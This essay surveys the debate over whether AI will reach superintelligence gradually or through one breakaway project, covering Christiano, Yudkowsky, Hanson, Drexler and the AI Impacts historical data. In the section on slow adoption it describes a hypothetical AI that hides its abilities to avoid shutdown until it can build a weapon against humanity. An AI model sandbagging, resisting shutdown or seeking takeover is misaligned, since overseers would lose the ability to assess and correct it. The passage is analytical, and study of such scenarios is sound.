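# Gradual AI progress or a separate superintelligence project

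## What is disputed when people ask whether AI progress will be gradual?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. People who expect it to be built disagree about what the world will look like just before it arrives. The gradual view is that slightly weaker systems will come first, and will already be useful and widely used when superintelligence arrives. The separate-project view is that superintelligence will come from a project whose systems are well ahead of those used in the economy and largely cut off from them.

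In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could quickly overtake all the others. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems safe, restated the case for gradual progress ten years later. Much planning depends on who is right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a gradual rise would make the coming upheaval obvious in advance and leave time to test systems slightly below human level, though it would also be muddled and hard to control. If one project suddenly pulled ahead, most people would have no such chance to prepare.

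### Models, training and deployment

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which are programs containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how the program responds to text, images or code. Developers train these models in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. The developer then trains the model further on worked examples, on human judgements of its answers, and on tasks with checkable results, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests. Rewarding successful attempts is called reinforcement learning.

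All of this uses compute, the computing power needed to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Chips that are serving customers aren't available for experiments, so a developer always has some reason to keep capacity for itself.

A developer can sell access to a finished model, publish the model itself, or keep it in-house. Internal deployment is the developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, before or without public release. Restricted release, in which selected users get access to a model or to some of its abilities, falls between full release and internal use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a recent example of internal deployment. METR, an independent research group that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its report of November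 5, 2026 describes three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October, and attributes much of the recent speed-up in the company's work to unreleased models.

"Civilian" and "frontier" describe different properties. A civilian system is one that its developer has sold or released for general use, however capable it is and even if a soldier is using it. A frontier project is an effort to build the most capable system possible, whether or not anybody can buy the result. A company's best model is both civilian and frontier if it goes on sale the week it is ready. The gradual view depends on the best civilian systems staying close in capability to what frontier projects build, while the separate-project view expects a gap to open between them.

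### Four claims under one word

People who call AI progress "gradual" may mean any of these:

- Smooth capability: what AI can do rises without large jumps.
- Early transformation: weaker systems transform the economy before superintelligence exists.
- Best system on sale: the most capable system in the world is one that people can buy.
- Close race: several developers stay near one another.

The literature has tended to combine the question of whether AI progress will be continuous with the question of how many people will be involved in it. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) contrasts a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Stories about the future usually pair sudden progress with a small group, but either could happen without the other.

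AI capability could improve smoothly without transforming the economy early on. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. The AI-driven part can grow steadily for years while remaining too small to show up in the total, which then rises late and suddenly. *AGI is not a milestone*, from AI as Normal Technology, also separates capability from economic effect, but by a different argument. It argues that no threshold such as AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people across most tasks) has special significance. Firms need many complementary innovations before a capable model makes them more productive, and they adopt those innovations at human speed.

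AI could transform the economy early even if the race between developers doesn't stay close. One company might supply the models that drive a doubling of the world economy, spend the revenue on compute, and get years ahead of its rivals. It wouldn't need a breakthrough, because a developer that improves smoothly but twice as fast as everyone else gets further ahead every month.

The best system could be on sale even if capability had jumped. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a scenario in which a single key insight takes AI from brute-force pattern matching to true intelligence. A company that found such an insight in March might start selling the resulting system in April.

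AI laboratories can also be in a close race while none of them sells its best system. If four laboratories each keep their newest model internal for six months, they can be level with one another while their customers all use older models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

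That last situation also makes it harder to check whether capability is growing smoothly. thezvi concedes that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' results don't fit that pattern, but outsiders have them only because Anthropic chose to share them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and redacted a lot of the report.

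Whether progress counts as smooth also depends on what is measured. In an exchange about Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, broke the trend in Go performance even though little of its technology was new. The same episode can accurately be called smooth on a chart of techniques and a jump on a chart of playing strength.

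Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* describes the mathematician I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" as a process in which smarter AI gets faster at making itself smarter. Such a feedback loop can make progress accelerate very steeply without a jump at any point.

### Takeoff, and the trouble with "slow" and "fast"

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The reading guide *Superintelligence 6* lays out his stages. A system passes human level, then reaches "crossover", where its own work becomes the main source of its further improvement. Later it matches the whole of human civilisation,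 and finally it becomes strongly superintelligent. The guide also raises the complaint that "takeoff" is a loaded word, because it brings to mind an aircraft or a rocket before anyone has argued about speed.

Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence. Christiano's main disagreement with his opponents is about what happens before superintelligence, including the years before human-level AI, which Bostrom's measure leaves out. Other authors start measuring earlier. Tom Davidson, in a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from the point at which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to the point at which it could automate all of them. If AI reached Davidson's 20% mark in some year, human level at every cognitive task four years later, and superintelligence one year after that, takeoff would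 last four years by Davidson's definition and one year by Bostrom's.

The word "slow" also causes confusion. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon says he long assumed that a slow takeoff meant one that took more calendar time. Christiano meant something closer to "continuous", and most of what he called slow would count as moderate on Bostrom's scale because it takes a few years. Raemon adds that a smooth takeoff may well be quicker, since people can use already useful AI to develop more AI, whereas in a sudden takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end. Raemon proposed the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

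Astral Codex Ten goes further, saying that the "slow" curve is higher at every point when the two are overlaid. Yudkowsky had objected to an earlier version of this claim, and I think his objection is fair as a criticism of the drawing.

 

Which curve is higher depends on when each one reaches superintelligence. If both reach it on the same day, the gradual curve lies above the sudden one until then. If the sudden breakthrough comes a few years earlier, the curves cross, which is how Yudkowsky would draw them. Calling progress "slow" therefore doesn't imply any particular date for superintelligence.

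We also can't infer much about the scale of the upheaval from whether progress is gradual. Astral Codex Ten includes a graph of British output in which the Industrial Revolution doesn't stand out from a smooth exponential curve.

### Christiano's output-doubling test

Christiano wanted a definition of slow takeoff that people could check, so he based it on world output, the total value of what the world produces. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

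If output grows at a constant annual rate g and doubles in n years, then (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. At about 3% growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Even in the "slow" scenario, then, the world economy grows about six times as fast as it would at 3% a year.

Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast depends on the order of events as much as on the growth rates. Suppose output grows by 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% in successive years and then by 100%. After the first four years it stands at 1.05 × 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.40 = 1.94 times its starting level, just short of a doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If growth in the first year is 10% instead, the figure is 2.03 and the takeoff counts as slow, although few people living through the two histories could tell them apart.

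Christiano described the fast alternative as growth going from 3% a year to 3000% (a doubling of output about every ten or eleven weeks) without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he instead expected growth to stay around 5% until an AI abruptly killed everyone, with no phase of 3000% growth in between. He was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, if consuming the solar system within days counts as a one-year doubling. Asking whether a four-year doubling will come first therefore separates the two men, even though Yudkowsky thought the wording of this test did not capture his view.

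The doubling test works less well as a test of smooth capability. If the AI part of the two-part economy begins at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year while the rest grows at 3%, total output grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. No four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast. If the AI part only triples each year, a four-year doubling does come first, and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet the AI part grows at a steady rate in both cases. The test measures how quickly AI's economic weight compounds, which bears on early transformation, and it gives no result if output never doubles within a year.

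History gives a rough idea of how unusual a fast takeoff would be. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for every time that world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled within four times that many years. He found two apparent cases: one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. Estimates for such remote periods are sparse, so this is only weak evidence that a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be rare but not unprecedented.

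### Two questions, four futures

The gradual view and the separate-project view disagree most directly about whether AI capability will improve smoothly and whether the best systems will be sold. Combining the answers gives four possible futures.

| | Best systems sold | Best systems withheld |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability smooth** | Each generation reaches customers, and superintelligence comes out of the same line of products | Products keep improving, while better models stay with their developers or with a government |
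| **Capability abrupt** | A company finds a decisive insight and sells the result at once | One project makes the leap in private, and the economy looks ordinary until it does |

Christiano's picture fits best under smooth and sold. AI as Normal Technology fits there too, though it predicts much slower economic effects, and in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) it made its framework conditional on no future discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner comes closest to smooth and withheld. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he forecast some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and a government can take over the best systems without any jump in their capabilities. Yudkowsky expects the abrupt and withheld case. In one of his sketches, a laboratory's staff debate whether to alert an outsider and decide against it. Abrupt and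 sold has the fewest defenders. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel might be one, since according to Noahpinion he expects AI to become good at AI research as suddenly as it became good at mathematics.

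## Why expect useful systems to lead to superintelligence step by step?

### Christiano's argument

Engineers usually build a poor version of a machine before they build a good one. Christiano based his 2018 case for gradual progress on that observation. Robin Hanson, according to Astral Codex Ten, expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains, but Christiano's argument doesn't depend on what kind of AI comes first. It has three premises and a conclusion:

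1. A slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself, so it comes first.
2. Many people are trying to build very capable AI, and they will invest heavily as it comes into view. Somebody will therefore build the slightly worse version once it is possible.
3. An AI slightly worse than superintelligence would already be worth a great deal. It would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
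4. AI will therefore have transformed the world before superintelligence arrives.

Yudkowsky and Christiano quote a passage of the essay that shows how the premises work together. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. For example, if the final training run costs $100 billion, the earlier one costs $50 billion. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so the earlier investor recovers the money by capturing about 0.1% of it for half a year. With many people looking for such opportunities, somebody would probably take this one.

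Christiano answers several objections by arguing that weaker systems will come first. Some people expect a sudden takeoff once AI can improve itself, and he replies that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Others point out that today's AI takes years to spread through companies, while a superintelligence could put itself to work at once. He expects systems between the two to take an intermediate time to come into use. Still others expect a threshold of generality, beyond which an AI can learn anything. He thinks that if generality is so useful, designers will accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early, and the first general systems will be weak.

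The argument depends mostly on the claim that a slightly worse AI would be nearly as valuable. This is easier to dispute than the claims that worse versions come first and that many people are trying to build them. Two systems can have similar designs but achieve very different things, just as a bridge that reaches 95% of the way across a river carries no traffic. This is Yudkowsky's main objection, and his favourite example is humans and chimpanzees.

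Christiano argues that developers aim at usefulness all along. A company choosing between a design that already does paid work and one that is 95% of the way to being able to do any will normally choose the first. If he is right, the value of AI should rise fairly smoothly even if some of its technical properties don't. The history of technology provides a partial test of this prediction.

The claim that worse versions come first must also specify how long before. If the nearly-superintelligent system appears only three weeks before the superintelligent one, nobody has time to transform an economy with it. *Foom & Doom 1*, a post sceptical of smooth takeoff, argues that a longer gap would require some obstacle to progress that is slow to remove. The obstacle would have to allow impressive systems that are clearly on the way to AGI, yet prevent superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years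 of experiments. The post offers no candidate because it finds none plausible.

For AI that resembles today's language models, compute is a plausible bottleneck. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and a developer that needs ten times as much compute has to wait for them. For AI built on a new understanding of how the brain learns, the main focus of *Foom & Doom 1*, existing data centres might be more than enough. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger if superintelligence comes from the present approach than from a replacement.

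If the argument works, AI has a larger impact before superintelligence arrives, which changes what superintelligence can do for its owner. A project that builds it in a world like that of 2018 faces rivals with nothing comparable. In the world Christiano describes, the same project faces companies and armies that already use something almost as good, so a lead of a few months gives it less of an advantage. His output-doubling test was an attempt to quantify this difference.

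### AI research as a collection of tasks

Christiano argues mostly from competition and says less about how one generation of AI helps to produce the next. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained that process in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was arguing against a picture common in earlier writing on superintelligence, in which a single AI agent rewrites its own code, becomes more intelligent, and uses the extra intelligence to rewrite itself again. An agent here means a system that pursues a goal through a series of its own decisions.

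Drexler starts from research and development, which he treats as ordinary work made up of separate tasks. His argument has three steps:

- Advances in AI will allow people to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
- The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
- Advances in AI will therefore allow people to automate and speed up all of AI research, bit by bit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but "bit by bit" is already in the first premise, so the argument can't persuade someone who expects automation to arrive all at once. It does show that AI can speed up its own development without anyone building an agent that rewrites itself.

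By 2017, researchers had already automated a few of these tasks with programs that searched for good training settings, better network designs, and better versions of the algorithm that adjusts a network's parameters. People still had to decide what each program should search through, and Drexler expected that to remain true for some time. Even so, researchers could test their ideas faster, and some of those ideas would improve the search programs.

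Drexler calls the eventual result "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS). A service is any task that a system does for somebody, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part. Developing a new service is also a service, and it breaks down into interpreting what the customer wants, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, watching it in use and upgrading it. When software can do all of these, the collection of services can produce whatever new ability people ask for. Drexler (2019) sums this up in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a set of workshop slides, by saying that the "C" (comprehensive) in CAIS fills the role of the "G" (general) in AGI.

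In this model, the feedback loop runs through the whole collection of tools and doesn't include the systems that customers use. A translation system, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop AI. Its developer can test it thoroughly before release and improve the next version with data from every copy in use. Drexler also thinks a self-rewriting agent would be harder to build than the services, so it would come later. By then, the world would already have superintelligent services for most purposes, including security services that could help contain the agent.

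Drexler says that basic AI technology could improve quickly, though people sometimes take his model as a forecast of slow progress. The model also doesn't require anyone to sell the research services. One company could own every tool in the loop, use them all internally and release only what it chose. Drexler's reasoning supports the claim that capability will grow through many partial steps, but it leaves open whether the public will have access to each one.

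### General-purpose agents

OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report came out. The models that followed are much more general than a translation service, since one model can translate a contract, write a program and explain a medical result. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work through a task over many steps. Four years after the report, Drexler reviewed his predictions in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model of how AI is developed and organised fitted reality quite well.

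Drexler's model seems right about the separation of development from use. A developer trains a model and sells access to it, then trains the successor in a separate process, where people and copies of existing models write code and run experiments. The unreleased Anthropic models that METR studied contribute to research in this way, helping to produce the next model without rewriting themselves. Drexler's model also allows for task-focused agents, as products that a service-developing system can supply.

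The part about specialisation has held up less well. If services are narrow, a better translation system doesn't improve chip design, and automation advances one task at a time. But improving a general model can raise performance on hundreds of research tasks at once, so automation could come in larger steps than Drexler's picture suggests, even if each model is only moderately better than the last.

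Agents also weaken his claim that an open-ended AI agent would offer nothing of compelling value beyond what services provide. A service is enough for translating a document, but the many people who want to be rich would prefer an agent that can look for ways to earn money and pursue them with little supervision.

According to *Foom & Doom 1*, current AI can do narrow parts of founding and running a company, while people repeatedly step in to assign tasks and keep the project on track. To the extent that this is still true, people join the services together. The post predicts that future AGIs will not need such help. The need for it shrinks as agents become able to finish longer tasks alone.

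### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano and Drexler both expect AI to improve as technologies normally do. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is one attempt to find out what is normal. AI Impacts collected historical records for measures such as the height of the tallest structure and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and looked for sudden jumps.

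They measured a jump by the number of years of earlier progress that arrived at once:

jump = (new value − last value) ÷ (usual progress per year) − years since the last value

Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts recorded jumps of at least ten years and called those of a hundred years or more "large". It called a jump "robust" if, in its judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly broke from it.

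*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one large jump. Of the 88 jumps in total, 39 were large, and only 14 of those were also robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the German Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

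Nuclear weapons are the most famous case, and Christiano himself treated them as the biggest exception to the usual pattern. Explosives can be compared by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this measure, which is two doublings, or about one every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500. That is just over eleven more doublings, or some 5,600 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts used more detailed data and put the jump at about 7,000 years.

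That calculation assumes exponential growth. If the earlier progress was linear, at 1.5 units per thousand years, the bomb was about three million years early. The jump was large under either assumption, but in less extreme cases the assumed shape of the trend can decide whether there was a jump at all. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the actual record looked more like a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that trend. The same ambiguity would arise in AI if AI research speeds itself up. An observer who expected steady exponential growth might report a jump when progress had only kept accelerating.

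### What the historical record can tell us about AI

The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and according to Discover they offered members of the public $50 to $500 for strong examples. About a third of the trends had a large, robust jump, and AI Impacts treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. But the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history, so they may also have missed jumps. Grace came away thinking that large jumps were more common than she had believed, though still not very common.

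The kind of measure also mattered a great deal. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the activity (such as the size of a ship), from measures of performance, which come close to that purpose (such as how well a medicine treats syphilis).

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years | Jumps per trend | Jumps of 100+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
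| Product feature | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

This fits Christiano's claim that progress is smoother in whatever people are directly trying to improve, but the support is weak because the performance row has only six trends. Grace lists the effect of direct effort on jumps as an open question.

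The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how one measure can jump while the technology improves gradually. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, a speed ocean liners did not average until 1909, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes then improved in both speed and range. When their range reached the roughly 1,600 miles needed in 1919, all the progress in speed since 1903 showed up in the Atlantic record at once, and the crossing became about four times as fast. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of 351 years for military cargo.

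Both sides can use this example. A measure that aeroplanes had barely affected for 16 years suddenly changed, much as AI might suddenly become able to replace a whole research team once it can work alone for long enough. But aeroplanes were already valuable for other purposes (the one that made the crossing was a modified bomber), and anyone who followed their range could have predicted the crossing. An AI would undermine Christiano's conclusion only if it were nearly capable of transforming the world and still had no other profitable use.

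AI Impacts examined only two trends in AI itself, and neither had a jump of ten years or more. Chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries, though AI Impacts had just two years of contest results to compare it with. Neither trend covers Go. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate investigation by Nuño Sempere, quotes a request from AI Impacts for research into Go programs, which the group considered a particularly important case.

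Measuring jumps in years is also awkward for a field that moves as quickly as AI. Ten years of progress in building height may add only a few floors, while three years of AI progress arriving at once could put one developer far ahead of every other. AI Impacts would not have counted that AI leap as a jump. The historical record is therefore better evidence against a leap of a century's progress than against the much smaller leap that a separate project would need.

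The historical frequency of large jumps depends on whether we measure it per year, per data point or as a share of progress. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, which gives roughly a 1% chance in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such jumps, so a field that sets twenty records in a decade would have about a 25% chance of at least one. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. This figure probably fits the question best, since we want to know whether a particular level of ability will arrive in a jump, whenever it arrives. Taken at face value, it would make a jump to superintelligence unlikely but far from negligible. It is only a rough starting point, because the selection of trends is a reason to lower it and AI's sensitivity to smaller jumps is a reason to raise it.

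Progress might also speed up after a jump. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of improvement, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and then began rising by 5.7. Grace cautions that she noticed the link between jumps and rate changes on a quick look and that somebody should check it.

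A large increase in spending can cause a sudden jump in technology, just as a new insight can. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, compared with a previous known record of about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but that nobody had wanted one until the German army set out to frighten Parisians. Christiano's investors would not have funded the guns in between, because a gun that shot half as high had no paying customers. Slightly worse AI does have paying customers, so a government has less room to produce a similar jump by outspending everyone else.

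## Why expect one project to break away from the rest?

### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. They debated again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014 (Dai and Crowley, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). The word "foom" comes from this debate. In Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, which collects the posts, the word refers to generally intelligent AIs improving their own capabilities very quickly.

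Hanson expected the arrival of AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, many people invent and improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps others build the next, as gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway. An AI project gets most of its parts and ideas from elsewhere, and other people soon pick up its improvements, so ability grows everywhere at once. Yudkowsky expected the growth to happen within one project. Once researchers had built something like a human mind, extra compute and the AI's own work would take it to superintelligence in a few hours or a few years, depending on where one started counting.

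Whether one project breaks away depends largely on how much of its own needs it can supply. Suppose a laboratory does 5% of the work its progress depends on, and suppliers, universities and competitors do the rest. If it doubles its speed on that 5%, the whole job takes 97.5% as long as before, and rivals still have access to the other 95%. If the laboratory's AI can do 95% of the work, the same doubling cuts the time to 52.5% of the original, and the laboratory can keep the entire improvement to itself.

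In 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone against Hanson. He argued that AI had turned out to be less specialised than Hanson expected, and that before DeepMind built AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, nobody had a program 90% as good. He added that between 2015 and 2020 reality had moved further from Hanson's position than his own forecasts had, and he counted this as a mistake. These cases show that one laboratory can lead a field for a while, but a local takeoff would also require the lead to reinforce itself, which did not happen in any of them.

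### Chimpanzees and humans

In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' brain technology but less than 10% of their effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten adds that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first made little difference, while the second led to language, mathematics and spaceships. Early humans had only needed brains good enough to chip handaxes and outwit one another, but those brains turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear power station. An AI project might likewise get a large result from a small change to its system.

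Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to produce technology. A simple change that would have made chimpanzees much better at science could therefore go unused for millions of years, whereas AI companies constantly look for such changes. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, which is possible only because management had ignored profit for so long.

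Yudkowsky accepts that progress towards generality should look somewhat different when designers are aiming for it. But natural selection adds genes slowly, and it added few between apes and humans. He concludes that some small design change must produce many abilities at once, and that a developer could come across it.

This is good evidence that such a change exists and weaker evidence that AI will reach it in one step. Yudkowsky himself described GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". It could handle a wide range of tasks without a chimpanzee's depth. Evolution produced nothing like that on the way to humans, so AI has already taken a different route, with an intermediate stage that people can use. Yudkowsky answers that the deeper kind of generality still exists and can be found.

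The example also suggests a rough timescale. The seven million years from our last common ancestor with chimpanzees to modern humans are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of AI's history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about a year. The comparison is forced, as Astral Codex Ten says, but a gap of one year would be too short for Christiano's four-year doubling of output.

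### A threshold for self-improvement

Christiano argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky was not persuaded, arguing that a threshold might separate the two levels, as in a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If the reaction starts with N splits, n generations later there are N × kⁿ splits.

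In a nuclear chain reaction, k is the average number of further atom splits that each split causes. If a reaction starts with a million splits, then after 10,000 generations the last generation has about 45 splits if k is 0.999 and about 22 billion if k is 1.001. By analogy, an AI soon stops improving if each improvement leads to slightly less than one further improvement, but keeps improving if each leads to slightly more than one. The first project to cross that threshold would get far ahead of its rivals, even if their technology was nearly the same.

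The mathematics also implies some warning before k reaches 1. When k is below 1, each initial improvement leads to 1 ÷ (1 − k) improvements in total, including itself. That makes 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. An AI near the threshold of 1 would therefore already multiply its developers' efforts many times over. People could use this warning only if k rose slowly enough for them to act. Yudkowsky notes that the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction, at the University of Chicago, was just below the threshold an hour earlier.

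Astral Codex Ten doubts that the analogy fits, because improvements to an AI don't decay. In its thought experiment, Elon Musk swaps his brain for an identical computer that he can edit, and he never dies. He takes a year to find his first improvement, which raises his IQ by one point. The second might take longer, since he has used up the easiest idea, or less time, since he is now slightly smarter. Either way, he eventually improves a great deal. On this account, any AI that can reliably improve itself has already crossed the threshold, and the remaining question is how fast it improves.

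Yudkowsky expects the leading project to move fast. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. If human engineers need 18 months to develop the next generation of chips, such a mind would need 47 seconds, provided that thinking were the only constraint. Astral Codex Ten points out that other inputs would matter more at these speeds, and that faster thinking by the designer doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a chip factory.

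Christiano looked for the moment when AI makes people and AI together twice as good at improving AI. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three. He thinks AI will overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, long before it can double its abilities in ten seconds. If a system could reach superintelligence in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month and would have got there first.

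Yudkowsky wouldn't accept that the speed of AI progress can be measured at all, and asked what the vertical axis on a graph of it would be. This left him and Christiano without a common scale on which to disagree. Astral Codex Ten sides with Christiano, because Yudkowsky's picture requires AI to help researchers slightly, then improve for a long time without becoming more useful to them, and then do everything. In many laboratories, junior staff do much of the work while a senior scientist solves the hardest problems, so it is evidently possible to do part of research without being able to do all of it.

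### Slow adoption and hidden ability

Weaker AI might also leave the economy unchanged. In 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that the remaining delay was bureaucratic. An AI that could do it in an hour would hardly help. Self-driving cars need official approval, building houses is illegal in many places where people want them, and perfect translation software wouldn't remove the legal barriers to migration. He therefore forecast ordinary growth until an AI could ignore such rules.

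An AI that wanted to avoid being switched off could make the change look even more abrupt by hiding its abilities. In Astral Codex Ten's version of the argument, the AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of defeating humanity. Its best plan is to seem less able than it is for the year it takes to reach 800, so people would see disappointing growth during that time.

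Christiano replied that plenty of valuable things face fewer obstacles than vaccines and houses, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might ban building them, but he thought it unlikely that all would. AI companies could also earn several hundred billion dollars a year doing technology research that firms already pay for. He conceded, however, that if people couldn't or wouldn't use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds, he thought a very fast takeoff was likely.

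Yudkowsky's point about regulation is a stronger objection to Christiano's output-doubling test than to gradual progress in AI itself. Approval rules hold back all developers' cars and medicines equally, but they could still help one project get ahead of the economy, because a laboratory can use its own model for research while the model's other uses wait for permission. Yudkowsky said that if economic growth reached 10% a year, clearly because AI had spread so widely, he would accept that Christiano's forecast was starting to come true.

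### Inventions away from the money

Competition narrows the gaps between projects only in the areas where they compete. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on transport, and the first atomic pile for a tiny part of its spending on military research. AlphaGo came from a team that Yudkowsky estimated at about 15 people, using a large company's hardware, when only small groups were working on similar programs. He thinks the decisive method in AI could likewise lie outside the areas that get most of the money. One project might spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million, even with trillions going into AI as a whole.

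Christiano answered that AlphaGo is what happens when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led, and that even then the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. In a crowded field, he argued, the leading teams have already found the easy gains. He also thought it unlikely that a technique could be crucial to general intelligence yet useless for everything AI companies were already doing. His argument depends on investment rising steadily, and he said he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view if research spending went from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Yudkowsky added that heavy investment doesn't rule out a lead, since the chip manufacturer TSMC was ahead of competitors who were also spending billions.

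### A brain in a box in a basement

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works like one, expects somebody to work out how the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, learns, and to build an AI on the same principle. He doesn't believe language models will ever become superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends an old scenario known as the "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team with little compute goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in a very short time.

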